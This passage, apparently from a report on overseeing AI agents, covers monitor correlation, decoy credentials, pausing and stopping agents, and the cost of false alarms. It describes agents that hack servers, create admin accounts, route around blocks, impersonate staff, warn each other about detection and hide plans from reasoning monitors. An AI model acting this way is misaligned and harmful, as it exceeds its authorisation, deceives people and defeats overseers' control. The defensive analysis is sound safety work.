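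In practice, two signals are usually correlated because the same unusual but legitimate work can trigger both. An agent doing an authorised hacking test may scan many ports and write about breaking into a machine, so a traffic rule and a reasoning monitor could both raise false alarms. Two classifiers that read the same packets are likely to be even more correlated. An organisation can measure this correlation by running both detectors on tasks known to be benign and counting how often both raise an alarm on the same task.

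Different detectors can also miss the same cases. An agent that quietly gives bad advice may produce neither suspicious traffic nor suspicious reasoning. An intruder who gains control of a machine may disable several sensors at once. OpenAI's plan therefore calls for overlapping, independent controls and warns that agents may attack the controls.

If the traffic detector raises an alarm and the other independent detector does not, the probability of misbehaviour falls from about 7% to about 1%. But if the other detector reads the agent's reasoning and the agent has learned not to mention its plans there, the lack of a second alarm should lower the probability by much less.

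The prior odds can differ between tasks too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark involved in the July incident, but those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as another task to be discussed there. It may make sense to use a lower alarm threshold for an agent that seems stuck on an impossible task.

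### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake password or access key that no legitimate task needs. The defender leaves it where an intruder might look and raises an alarm if anyone tries to use it. The attempt usually produces a login request, which the defender can detect in the network record or at the service the credential appears to unlock.

A decoy can be useful even if few misbehaving agents use it. Suppose it catches 10% of misbehaving tasks and causes a false alarm in one of every 100,000 benign ones. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, which raises the probability of misbehaviour from one in 1,000 to about 91%. Detecting the other 90% of misbehaving tasks, which never touch the decoy, would still require another detector.

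OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires and automated tests of whether its controls work. Decoy keys might have been effective in July, because OpenAI's agents searched for exposed credentials and tried the ones they found. Decoys would be less reliable for an agent assigned to find leaked passwords, since it might have a legitimate reason to test one.

Agents that communicate could warn one another about decoys. On the July message board, some agents warned newcomers away from information they believed would lead to disqualification. A defender might therefore need to use different decoys for different agents and replace them regularly.

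### Blocking, pausing and stopping

Blocking a request prevents one action but leaves the agent free to try another. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, asked about 40 agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find nonexistent official answers to benchmark questions, and told them never to give up. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) reports that the agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the nonprofit research institute behind the benchmark. When the researchers blocked one of the site's addresses, the agents switched to another. When the researchers barred direct connections, one agent got the site's pages through an outside service.

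Epoch AI noticed the unusual activity and set up an "agent hotline" through which the agents could message its staff. Over the next three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, in some of which they impersonated Epoch employees or falsely claimed to be engineers. These messages made the agents' aims much clearer than a list of requests would have. But the agents continued their activity meanwhile, so this approach is risky when agents could do serious damage.

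Repeated attempts to get around a block are a good reason to pause the agent. Pausing stops further actions, preserves the agent's files and memory for investigators, and lets the agent resume if the alarm was false. Research on AI control, which designs safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to defeat them, includes many proposals for combining monitors with such restrictions.

Under OpenAI's plan, its reasoning monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

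Under OpenAI's new rule, a test is paused unless responders can show that the alert is false. On June 27, responders traced a port sweep to agents misusing the package service but let the test continue. The new rule might not have applied in that case, because OpenAI describes it for its reasoning monitors and the port-sweep alert came from a separate security tool. The company is developing broader escalation rules that also cover security signals.

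A response within an hour could have limited the July attack considerably, because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of machines. But an hour is too long to prevent smaller thefts. The agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file, which would take less than ten minutes to transfer at 10 megabits a second.

Anthropic's new classifier acts sooner, blocking a tool call before it runs if it detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape a test environment. It also ends the task and alerts a person. This can prevent the first harmful action, but a false alarm ends legitimate work before anyone reviews the alert.

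Anthropic also changed its practices for cybersecurity evaluations and asked outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow the new practices. Environments should have no internet access by default, except to the model itself, and evaluators should verify this before each evaluation. Prompts should state which targets and actions are allowed. A monitor given those limits should check the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and end the exercise if the model exceeds them.

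After deciding to stop its agents, an organisation still has to find everything that is running. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used to communicate. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family responsible, but on July 29 they found and shut down another version. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt evaluations by type of agent or task.

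### The cost of wrongful stops

Stopping a benign task wastes computing time and delays the person who needs the result. If an organisation paused every task flagged by the single detector in the earlier table, and each review took 30 minutes, false alarms would pause agents for a total of about 550 hours a day. Requiring two independent alarms would reduce this to about six hours, but more misbehaving agents would continue working.

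The right threshold depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of misbehaviour after an alarm, C the cost of a wrongful stop and L the loss that a correct stop would prevent. Stopping has the lower expected cost when pL > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose pausing a small task costs $50 and could prevent a $5,000 loss. The threshold is about 1%, so the single alarm with a probability of 7% justifies a pause. If stopping a large training run would cost $100,000 and could prevent a $1 million loss, the threshold is about 9%, and the organisation should look for more evidence first. In the meantime, it might block outside connections if the run can continue without them.

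Stopping whole categories of work can be very disruptive. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Earlier in the year, it had frozen all changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

Pressure to avoid wrongful stops can also lead people to dismiss correct alarms. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed its monitors' warnings about training environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning while trying to make the warnings more precise.
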